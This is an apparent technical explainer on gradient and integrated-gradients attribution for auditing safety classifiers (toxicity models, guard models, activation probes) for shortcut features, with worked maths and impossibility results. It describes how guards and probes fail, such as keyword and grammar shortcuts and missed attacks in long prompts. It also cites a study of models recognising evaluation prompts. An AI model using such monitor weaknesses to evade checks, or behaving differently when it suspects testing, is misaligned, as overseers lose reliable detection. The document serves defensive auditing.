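# Attribution methods for finding shortcut features in safety classifiers

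## Safety classifiers, shortcuts and features particular to one network

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a text, such as a comment under a news article, a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, is harmful. Developers train these classifiers on labelled examples, and the classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the labels but don't make a text harmful. Attribution methods are one way to look for shortcuts. They score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the classifier's output, usually using the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as that part changes. Integrated gradients, a widely used variant, averages the gradient along a path from a blank reference input to the real text. The scores may misdescribe the network, or they may describe it correctly but reveal a quirk that a second network trained on the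 same data would not have.

### Three kinds of safety classifier

Toxicity classifiers grew out of online comment moderation. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offers a free one called Perspective API. It takes a comment and returns a toxicity score, plus scores for narrower attributes such as insult, profanity and threat (Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that will probably make somebody leave the discussion. Jigsaw is closing the service, which runs until 31 December 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). The toxicity classifiers that researchers train themselves can be simpler. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) studied some that label a sentence 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic.

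A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to judge the prompts or responses of another model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built an early one at Meta, described in *Llama Guard*. They didn't simply reuse the tools for comments because users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them, which makes judging a prompt a different task from judging a response. Llama Guard's input states which of the two to judge, lists and describes the forbidden categories, gives the conversation and specifies the output format. The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word is the score. If the word is "unsafe", a second line names the violated categories.

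Later guard models vary this pattern. The model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third verdict, "controversial", and also outputs whether a response was a refusal. The model in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) takes its policy as a yes-or-no question and converts its raw outputs for "yes" and "no" into a continuous score. Some guards reason before they answer, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which *AprielGuard* (2025) describes as following a user-written policy. This reasoning complicates attribution because the verdict then depends partly on text the guard generated.

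An activation probe does not read text at all. It reads activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) while it processes a conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained such probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind averages a weighted sum over the tokens:

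$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $x_j$ the activations for token $j$ at one middle layer, and $w$ a list of weights learned in training. The probe adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the conversation if that number exceeds a threshold. Since the language model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe requires almost no extra computation. Google DeepMind drew on the study when it put probes into Gemini, and Anthropic combines linear probes with separate classifiers, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026).

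A safety classifier usually bases each verdict on a number, and an attribution method divides that number among the parts of the input. If the classifier is a probe on a language model's activations, the auditor has to trace the number back through the language model to attribute it to words rather than activations.

### Shortcut features and intended features

Suppose a company trains a guard model on prompts from two places. The harmful half comes from a red team, people the company pays to attack its systems, and 95 per cent of these prompts are commands, such as "Write a phishing email to a pensioner." The harmless half comes from a help forum, and 95 per cent of these are questions, such as "Why does my router keep dropping the connection?" A network could then classify about 95 per cent of all the prompts correctly by learning that commands are harmful and questions are harmless, with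 little regard for what the user wants.

Grammatical form is a shortcut feature here, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. It helps on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails when the data change. The intended feature, which works in both settings, is what the user asks for. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction for models that learn to refuse harmful requests. It separates a prompt's intent from its formatting and from trigger words such as "exploit", which often accompany harmful requests but also appear in innocent ones. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) report in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that real guard models also have the fault of relying on keywords.

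Developers commonly measure accuracy on a random held-out part of their data, and this test would not catch the grammar rule. Inan and colleagues, for example, split their 13,997 labelled prompts and responses at random, using three quarters for training and one quarter for evaluation, though they also tested on two public benchmarks. If the company does the same, the prompts it holds back have the same two origins as the rest, so the grammar rule scores 95 per cent on them. On a test set in which half the prompts of each class were commands, the rule would score 50 per cent, no better than chance.

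Geirhos and colleagues showed the same failure with pictures. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with this layout, but did no better than chance when the objects moved. Shape, position or the number of white pixels could each be used to classify the training pictures. People judge shape to be the right rule, but nothing in those pictures indicated that.

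In the guard example, the held-back prompts contain some evidence of the shortcut. One in twenty breaks the pattern, and the grammar rule gets all of these wrong. An auditor who sorted the test prompts into commands and questions would see the problem at once, but would first need a reason to suspect grammar. The main use an auditor could have for attribution is to find that reason.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why a network may settle for a 95 per cent rule when intent predicts the label better. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's synthetic data, a core feature indicated the label 90 per cent of the time, and a shortcut feature did so less often but had a much larger amplitude in the input. Networks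 relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. In the guard example, grammar is plausibly the more available feature, because the first word is often enough to identify a command, whereas intent can take a whole paragraph to work out. If so, many networks would learn the same shortcut.

Probes can also learn shortcuts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probes for the truth of statements that failed on simple negations and may have learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. However, failure on unfamiliar data does not prove that a probe relies on a shortcut. The averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 13.69 per cent of short attacks and 99.13 per cent of attacks inside very long prompts,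 probably because averaging dilutes the signal from a few harmful tokens when most tokens are harmless.

### Three questions about one cue

Suppose an attribution method highlights the opening verb in the command "Write a birthday poem for my aunt", which the company's guard has wrongly flagged. The auditor first needs to find out whether this network's verdict depends on the cue. If changing the cue alters the score or the verdict, the cue is decision-relevant. The natural check is to change one thing in the input and watch the output, a contrastive evaluation that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The auditor could try "Could you write a birthday poem for my aunt?" However, text edits rarely change only one thing. This one turns the command into a question but also adds words, and the network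 may be reacting to those.

Other networks trained on the same data may or may not depend on the same cue. A feature is shared if they would also use it, and network-specific if this network uses it but others do not, even though they differ from it only in architecture or random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes in its review of earlier work that different starting weights alone can lead networks to use different features.

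D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of the language model BERT, identical except for the seed of their original training, and fine-tuned each twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 networks did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared how similar each network rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to "a doctor is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The gap between the two ratings correlated with the real share of women in each occupation, at only 0.3 in some networks and as much as 0.7 in others. The seed made a large difference to the strength of this shortcut, a difference the ordinary test did not reveal. But even 0.3 is well above zero, so all the networks shared the association to some extent. Whether a shortcut is shared or network-specific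 is therefore better treated as a matter of degree.

Toxicity classifiers that differ only in their random seed can give different verdicts on the same text. Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned one classifier 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 networks that performed about as well as a published reference model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34.2 per cent of the test texts. Adding networks can raise that figure but never lower it, so the average disagreement between two networks, 8.3 per cent, is the better guide. For a second classifier, the corresponding figures were 23.9 and 6.9 per cent. The networks disagreed even on some sentences where the human annotators had been unanimous. These results don't show that the networks used different features, since two networks can weigh the same cues slightly differently and land on opposite sides of the threshold.

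Whether a feature is particular to one network also depends on which other networks it is compared with. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds. Choosing the best seed by validation loss typically lowered the test loss by 0.003 compared with a middling seed, while switching from the averaging probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. A cue that appears with every seed may still disappear when the architecture changes.

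Finally, someone has to say what the label "harmful" is supposed to mean and judge whether the cue is relevant to it. Retraining cannot settle this. Even if several networks all use the cue, they may have learned either the intended feature or the same shortcut.

The answers combine freely, as some cues from the invented guard model show.

| Cue | Does this network's verdict depend on it? | Would other networks depend on it? | Does it bear on harm? | What the auditor does |
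|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asks for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaves it alone |
| Command or question | Yes | Yes | No | Corrects the data |
| An exclamation mark at the end | Yes | No | No | Retrains the network |
| The word "the", which the attribution method highlights | No | No | No | Distrusts the method |

The exclamation mark affects the guard's decision, even though it is a feature particular to one network. The user's request is a feature the networks share, and it is the one the company wanted the guard to learn. A feature can also be both intended and particular to one network, for example if only one network detects a stated wish to hurt somebody. Retraining might then remove a useful feature.

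In the last row, the method has produced a highlight that doesn't correspond to any feature the network uses. To a person reading the coloured text, it looks the same as the other three. Finding the same highlight in ten retrained networks wouldn't help tell them apart if the method derives it mostly from the text and hardly at all from the network.

### What the auditor does in each case

A shared shortcut calls for different data, since retraining on the old data with a new seed will most likely produce the same rule. The company would add harmful questions and harmless commands until grammar no longer predicts the label. The Qwen3Guard developers did something similar when they paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for starting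 with the data: guards trained on datasets with a skewed cue shared the resulting shortcut, while guards trained on a differently built dataset showed it much less. Removing the shortcut may not be enough, since Tasawong and colleagues found that a robust guard also needs training that promotes the intended features.

If the cue is network-specific, the data may be acceptable as it is, and it takes less work to train several networks with new seeds and pick one than to change the data. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for the choice, because in the BERT experiment it was only weakly related to reliance on the gender association (a rank correlation of 0.21). The auditor has to test the candidates on the cue itself and then look for new quirks, because a new seed can introduce them.

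Neither remedy helps when the highlight is an artefact, and working on it may leave a real shortcut in place. An unchanged score after the auditor changes the highlighted words suggests an artefact, but it can also occur when the network finds the same information elsewhere in the prompt. For example, a network that relies on grammar may use both the opening verb and the missing question mark, so changing only one may have no effect. The auditor should change both together before concluding that the highlight is an artefact.

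## How gradient and path-averaged attributions are computed

An auditor attributes the safety classifier's "harmful" score to the words of "Write a birthday poem for my aunt" by measuring how the score responds to each token, either at the prompt itself or averaged over several inputs.

### From a prompt to a gradient

A language model splits the prompt into tokens and looks each one up in a table of embeddings, which are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can change the word "Write" by 1 per cent, but software can change its embedding by 1 per cent and compute the effect on the output. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, with $d$ components $x_{ik}$, and let $f$ be the output. The gradient for the token is

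$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This is also a vector of $d$ numbers. One forward pass computes $f$, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens.

The auditor still has to turn each vector into a single score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compare the usual ways of doing this:

$$s_i^{L1} = \sum_k |g_{ik}| \qquad s_i^{L2} = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2} \qquad s_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_{ik}$$

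Suppose a token's embedding has two components and the gradient is $(3, -3)$. The L1 norm is 6, the L2 norm is about 4.2 and the mean is 0, so the mean gives this token the same score as one with no influence. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the L2 norm is proportional to the largest change in the output that a small shift of fixed length in the embedding can cause. Neither norm can be negative, so they measure how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token raises or lowers it.

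Gradient times input does have a sign:

$$s_i^{G \times I} = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\,x_{ik}$$

The reason for multiplying the gradient by the input is clearest in a linear model, where each weight times its input is exactly what that input adds to the output. The averaging probe from the previous section is linear in the activations, and its gradient is $w/n$ at every token, so a gradient norm would give all the tokens the same score. Gradient times input gives $w^{\top}x_j/n$, the amount that token $j$'s activations add. In a deep network, the output isn't linear in the embeddings, so the product only approximates what each token adds.

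Gradients can also be noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient for a single pixel could fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to average the gradient over $N$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_r)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_r \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

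For images, *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) recommends noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies. These findings rest on visual inspection, and the settings may not suit embeddings, where the noise moves each token to a point that corresponds to no word. Averaging also doesn't fix the faults of the underlying method, as *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out.

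### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients (IG) takes its average over a much longer distance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for missing information, and a straight line from there to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_{ik} = (x_{ik}-x'_{ik})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\,d\alpha$$

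At $\alpha = 0$ the network receives the baseline and at $\alpha = 1$ the full prompt. All the tokens move together, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every embedding is halfway between its baseline and its real value. In practice software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\text{IG}_{ik} \approx (x_{ik}-x'_{ik})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{j}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

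The score of token $i$ is the sum of $\text{IG}_{ik}$ over the components $k$. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much compute as a plain gradient.

IG has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i\sum_k \text{IG}_{ik} = f(x) - f(x')$$

This follows from ordinary calculus. A small move along the path changes $f$ by the sum, over all the inputs, of gradient times movement. Adding up these changes along the path gives the total change in $f$, and IG splits this total by input. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore interprets each token's score as its share of the effect of inserting the whole prompt, which is a different quantity from the effect of inserting the token alone.

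IG and the plain gradient also satisfy implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines as depending only on the function a model computes, not on how the model computes it. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass scores backwards by their own rules and lack this property. This matters to an auditor comparing retrained guards, because training can store the same function in different weights, and a difference in attributions that came only from the weights would be meaningless. However, the guarantee applies only to networks that agree at every point in the embedding space. Two guards could give the same verdict on every prompt anyone can type and still differ at points between word embeddings. IG's path runs through those points, so the two guards could receive different attributions.

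### A saturated classifier

Suppose a classifier's harm score is $f = \min(1, s+h)$, where $s$ is 1 if a shortcut is present, such as the prompt being a command, and $h$ is 1 if the prompt contains a real harm cue. A harmful command has $s = h = 1$, but either cue alone would give the full score of 1.

At this input $s+h$ is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either cue leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though the cues produced the output. This is called saturation. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with a noise level of 0.2 on each cue, only about 2 in 10,000 noisy copies fall below the cap.

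IG from a zero baseline moves along the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each cue is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each cue scores the average, 0.5. The scores sum to 1, which equals $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, as completeness requires.

Yet removing either the shortcut or the harm cue alone leaves the output at 1. The cues are redundant, and only removing both brings the output down to 0. The score of 0.5 does not predict the effect of any single edit. Two other classifiers with the same inputs and IG scores show this more clearly.

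| Output | When it reaches 1 | Gradient for $s$ | IG for $s$ | Fall in output if only $s$ goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, s+h)$ | Either cue is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $(s+h)/2$ | Each cue adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\max(0, s+h-1)$ | Only with both cues | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In these small examples, the plain gradient equals the effect of removing one cue, but this may not hold in a large network. The gradient would still mislead an auditor about the saturated classifier because it makes both cues look unimportant. IG correctly shows that the two cues together account for the output, but it can't distinguish cues that can substitute for each other from cues that only work together.

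### Choosing the output, baseline, steps and sign

**Logit or probability.** A classifier usually computes an unbounded number, the logit $z$, and squeezes it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every token in a prompt, so switching from logits to probabilities rescales the plain gradients without changing how the tokens rank. Along IG's path, however, $p$ changes from step to step, so using probabilities gives extra weight to steps where $p$ is near 0.5, and the ranking can change. This is consistent with Bastings and colleagues' finding that the choice affected IG but made hardly any difference to the other gradient methods. The choice also affects comparisons between prompts. At $p = 0.999$ the factor is about 0.001, so a plain gradient of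 the probability nearly vanishes on the prompts the guard classifies with the highest confidence.

**Baseline.** IG scores are relative to a chosen baseline, and any component that equals its baseline scores 0. Smilkov and colleagues illustrate the problem with gradient times input, which has an implicit baseline of zero. If black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background always scores 0. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the embedding of a mask token, which its model learned during training to treat as missing text. The paper notes that ordinary language models, which predict the next token, have no such token, and that zero vectors and padding tokens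 are unfamiliar inputs to them. Most guard models are of this type, so they have no obviously right baseline.

One response is to use many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw them from a dataset $D$ and average, a method they call expected gradients:

$$\text{EG}_{ik} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_{ik}-x'_{ik})\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\right]$$

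Each sample uses one random baseline and one random point on the path from it, which avoids computing a full integral for every baseline. The scores now add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. In the saturated example, suppose the four combinations of $s$ and $h$ are equally common as baselines. Three of them already have the same output as the input, 1, so each cue scores 0.125 instead of 0.5. A cue that is common in the reference data can therefore look weak. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for treating every baseline as equally relevant, and proposes weighting them to suit the input. Text poses a further difficulty because the method subtracts embeddings position by position, so it compares the third word of a poem request with the third word of a forum question, even if the two are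 unrelated.

Using a single matched prompt as the baseline avoids some of these problems. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defines gradient times input and IG with a second real prompt in place of the blank baseline, although it applies them to a model's internal components. An auditor could compare "Write a phishing email" with "Write a birthday email" in the same way. The scores would then divide up the difference between the classifier's outputs on two real prompts, though the points between the prompts would still be artificial.

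A distant baseline also makes the attribution depend on the model's behaviour far from the prompt. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, give a function whose two inputs have weights 1 and 4 when both are at most 1, and weights 4 and 1 when both are above 1. At $(1.5, 1.5)$ the first input has the greater weight, but IG from zero gives the second a higher score because two thirds of the path lies where the weights are reversed. They propose using a baseline in the same linear region as the input. In the saturated example that region is flat, so both cues would score 0 again.

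**Number of steps.** With five steps, IG gives each cue in the saturated example a score of 0.4, and the total of 0.8 is 20 per cent below the true change. With 25 steps, each cue scores 0.48 and the shortfall is 4 per cent. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5 per cent of the true change, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ and add steps if the two differ. This check detects errors in the arithmetic but does not show whether the baseline is a good one.

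With a zero baseline and a single step, the sum above is gradient times input. When Bastings and colleagues planted cues in the training data of BERT classifiers, zero-baseline IG with 100 or 1,000 steps found the cues no better than gradient times input.

**Signed or unsigned scores.** Summing the components of IG preserves completeness and gives each token a signed score, positive if it pushes the output towards "harmful" and negative if it pushes the other way. Taking a norm loses both completeness and the sign. An auditor may still want the size of the effect regardless of direction. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) sums the signed components first and only then converts each token's score to its share of the absolute total. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) combines tokens into segments and measures strength separately from how consistently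 the tokens in a segment point the same way. Negative scores are worth checking when looking for shortcuts, because a cue that wrongly marks prompts as safe has a negative score and would not appear in a list of positive ones.

### Guards that answer with a word

When a guard model answers with a word, the auditor can take the number to explain from the position where the verdict is due. The model computes a logit there for every token in its vocabulary, and the natural target is the difference between two of them:

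$$f = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{safe}}}$$

If the tokenizer splits the verdict words, the auditor can use the first token at which they differ.

The difference is better than the logit for "unsafe" alone because many tokens raise that logit without favouring either verdict. For example, the instruction to answer with "safe" or "unsafe" raises both logits. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows the effect with GPT-2, which continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Attribution for "barking" alone mostly highlights "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing", whereas attribution for "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog". In tests on sentences where a grammatical rule determined which earlier word mattered, contrastive scores generally agreed with the rule better than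 ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones.

*First Token Matters* (2026) uses the same construction for refusals, applying IG to the difference between the logits for "Sorry" and "Okay". In a reasoning model that tended to comply with harmful requests, words such as "Write", "detailed" and "tutorial" received most of the attribution, and "bomb" received much less than in an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

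Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, give a full recipe for a one-word verdict. They wanted to know which parts of a prompt lead two small language models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, to classify it as a test rather than a real user's request. The steps carry over directly to a guard:

1. They placed each of 300 prompts inside a fixed set of instructions that demanded one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment".
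2. They took the difference between the logits for these two words at the final position.
3. They computed gradients at 50 steps from a zero baseline, averaged them, multiplied by the input embeddings and added up the components for each token.
4. They set the scores of the instructions to zero, so that only the tokens of the prompt itself kept a score.

This took about 15,000 forward and backward passes, against 300 for a plain gradient.

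After the fourth step, the remaining scores no longer add up to anything the auditor can check, because some of the change in $f$ is attributed to the instructions. The instructions also still fade in along the path, so at the early steps the model receives a faint prompt together with a faint question. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* avoids both problems by leaving the template tokens unchanged in the baseline and replacing only the user's text with padding. The template then scores exactly 0, and the scores of the user's tokens add up to the whole difference in $f$ between the real prompt and an empty one. This seems the better choice for a guard, whose template contains the policy it is supposed to apply. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) also restricts its zero baseline to the user's tokens, in a study of which earlier messages led a chatbot to an unsafe reply. Its IG scores were little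 better than chance at ranking the responsible passages above the others (an AUROC of 53.3 per cent, where guessing gives 50), so a sensible baseline does not guarantee accurate scores.

### Pooling scores into a list of suspect cues

One highlighted prompt says little about a guard's habits. To look for a shortcut, the auditor combines the scores over a corpus, for example by averaging over all $N_v$ occurrences of a token $v$:

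$$S(v) = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{p}\ \sum_{i:\,t_i^{(p)}=v} s_i^{(p)}$$

Here $t_i^{(p)}$ is token $i$ of prompt $p$ and $s_i^{(p)}$ is its score. Sorting the tokens by $S(v)$ puts the strongest candidates for "harmful" at the top and the strongest candidates for "safe" at the bottom.

Sundararajan and colleagues did something like this informally with a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. Many of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. But the name "charles" triggered the yes-or-no category, probably because of a coincidence in the training data.

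A word's rank depends on whether its scores are added or averaged across occurrences. If "write" occurs 200 times with an average score of 0.3 and "the" occurs 5,000 times with an average of 0.02, adding the scores puts "the" first, with 100 against 60. Averaging puts "write" first, but it also lets a word that occurred once, in an unusual prompt, reach the top. Singh and Chaudhary therefore dropped tokens that appeared fewer than three times. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for words that make 25 language models refuse harmless requests. For each model, they trained a small classifier to imitate its refusals and applied IG to the classifier. They then divided each IG score by the word's frequency in English and kept the top three tokens of each prompt. Because the scores come from the classifier, a word on their list might reflect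 a quirk of the classifier rather than of the language model. The list also included "ians", a fragment that could come from many different words.

Pooling can hide a shortcut by cancelling opposite effects. If "kill" raises the score in "kill my neighbour" and lowers it equally in "kill a frozen process", the average is 0. Averaging absolute values would show that the word matters, but not that its effect depends on context. Pooling also loses combinations of words. Bastings and colleagues cite film-review classifiers that rely on phrases like "3 out of 10", but a list of single tokens would contain only "3", which means nothing by itself. The grammar rule from the previous section would be even harder to spot. Its evidence would be spread over "write", "give", "list" and dozens of other opening verbs, some too rare to pass the frequency filter, and the list would not show that they all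 came first in the sentence. Recording each token's position and grammatical role along with its score would help, but only an auditor who already suspected such a rule would think to do it.

How concentrated the scores are can also be suggestive. In Singh and Chaudhary's study, the top 5 per cent of tokens carried about 70 per cent of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 per cent in Phi-3 Medium, which they interpret as a shift from matching surface patterns to reading the context. The inference is weak, because a guard that correctly reacted to one dangerous word would also have concentrated scores. They then gave the pooled lists to another language model, which rewrote prompts to sound like real use. The rewriting alone changed the verdict on 59.5 per cent of prompts for Phi-3 Mini and 48 per cent for Phi-3 Medium. However, the rewriting model also had general instructions to remove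 test-like language, so the changes don't show that the words IG picked out were responsible. A cleaner test would remove only the listed words and compare the result with removing equally common unlisted words.

### Other paths and second-order terms

Several newer methods address the unnatural inputs on IG's straight-line path. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the line with a path through the embeddings of real words, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) spaces points evenly along the line before looking for the nearest words. The search makes such methods computationally intensive, according to *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), though they keep completeness.

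Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and different paths can divide that sum differently. In the saturated example, a path that raises $s$ from 0 to 1 before changing $h$ gives the shortcut a score of 1 and the harm cue a score of 0. The opposite order reverses the scores. The straight-line path treats the two cues alike, but this equal treatment is a rule for sharing credit and adds no information about the network.

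*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time from a mask token to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, so the intermediate inputs stay closer to real text. By the same calculus that gives completeness, the word's score before rescaling must equal the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. An auditor could compute this difference from two forward passes, without gradients. It is 0 for both cues in the saturated example, so the method, unlike IG, does not detect redundant cues.

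Second-order methods are meant for places where the gradient is zero or nearly so but a larger change would still matter. They use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine it with two other quantities:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

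$S_i$ is the sensitivity estimated from the Hessian, and $I_i$ measures how much the model's predictions change when token $i$ is masked. $M_i$ measures how much information flows from the token to the output through the attention layers, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights that the user sets. The score is never negative, so it can't separate cues for "harmful" from cues for "safe". It also wouldn't help with the saturated example, because the output is flat around the input, so the second derivatives are zero as well, and masking either cue alone changes nothing.

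## What the theorems say attribution can and cannot tell

Three small classifiers in the previous section had the same IG scores but responded differently when the shortcut was removed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the model could be almost any function, every complete and linear attribution method can give the same scores to models that respond differently to changes in a feature. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. IG is both complete and linear. So is SHAP, a popular method that switches features between real and baseline values in different combinations and averages each feature's effect on the output.

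### Attribution as a hypothesis test

An auditor who reads an attribution usually wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test of whether the output stays the same or changes when the feature moves by up to some distance $\delta$ from its current value. The auditor sees the scores but not the model, and chooses between the two hypotheses using a rule, which may be randomized. For example, the rule might be that any score above 0.1 indicates an effect.

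Let $F_1$ be the models whose output changes and $F_0$ the models whose output doesn't. The sensitivity and specificity of the rule are its success rates on the least favourable model in each group:

$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f\in F_1} P(\text{rule reports an effect}) \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f\in F_0} P(\text{rule reports no effect})$$

The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

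$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

An auditor who ignores the scores and reports an effect at random 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. That already reaches the limit, so in the worst case, looking at the scores can't improve on guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model to behave in any way near the input and compensate elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this second assumption moderate and easily satisfied by neural networks.

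### One score, several behaviours

The function $f(x) = x^2 - x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, shows how the proof works. The gradient is $2x-1$, so

$$\text{IG} = (1-0)\int_0^1 (2\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = 0$$

The gradient is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, and the two halves cancel, so the feature's score is zero. But the feature matters, since the slope at the input is 1 and raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. Completeness requires a score of zero here because $f(1)$ and $f(0)$ are both 0 and there is only one feature. SHAP also gives 0.

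A model that always outputs 0 also gets a score of 0. If the auditor's rule reports an effect with probability $q$ when the score is 0, it is correct for $x^2-x$ with probability $q$ and for the constant model with probability $1-q$. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1-q$, which gives the theorem's bound.

Nothing depends on the score being zero. These three models all score 0.5 at the same input and baseline:

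| Model | IG for $x$ | Change in output when $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(x, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $0.5x$ | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| $1.5x - x^2$ | 0.5 | −0.06 |

The same construction works with many features if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. IG and SHAP then score feature $j$ by the difference between its function's values at the input and at the baseline, so the function's values elsewhere don't affect the score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that the scores for a function of one feature are fixed for any method that is complete and gives zero to features that never affect the output. If the method is also linear, the scores for sums of such functions are fixed too.

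### Gradients and small changes

The plain gradient is not complete, and it does separate the models in the table, with slopes of 0, 0.5 and −0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it answers the auditor's question correctly for small enough changes. How small depends on how fast the gradient itself can change. If the gradient is $g$ at the input and its rate of change never exceeds $\beta$, a step $\delta$ moves the output in the direction the gradient predicts whenever

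$$|\delta| < \frac{2|g|}{\beta}$$

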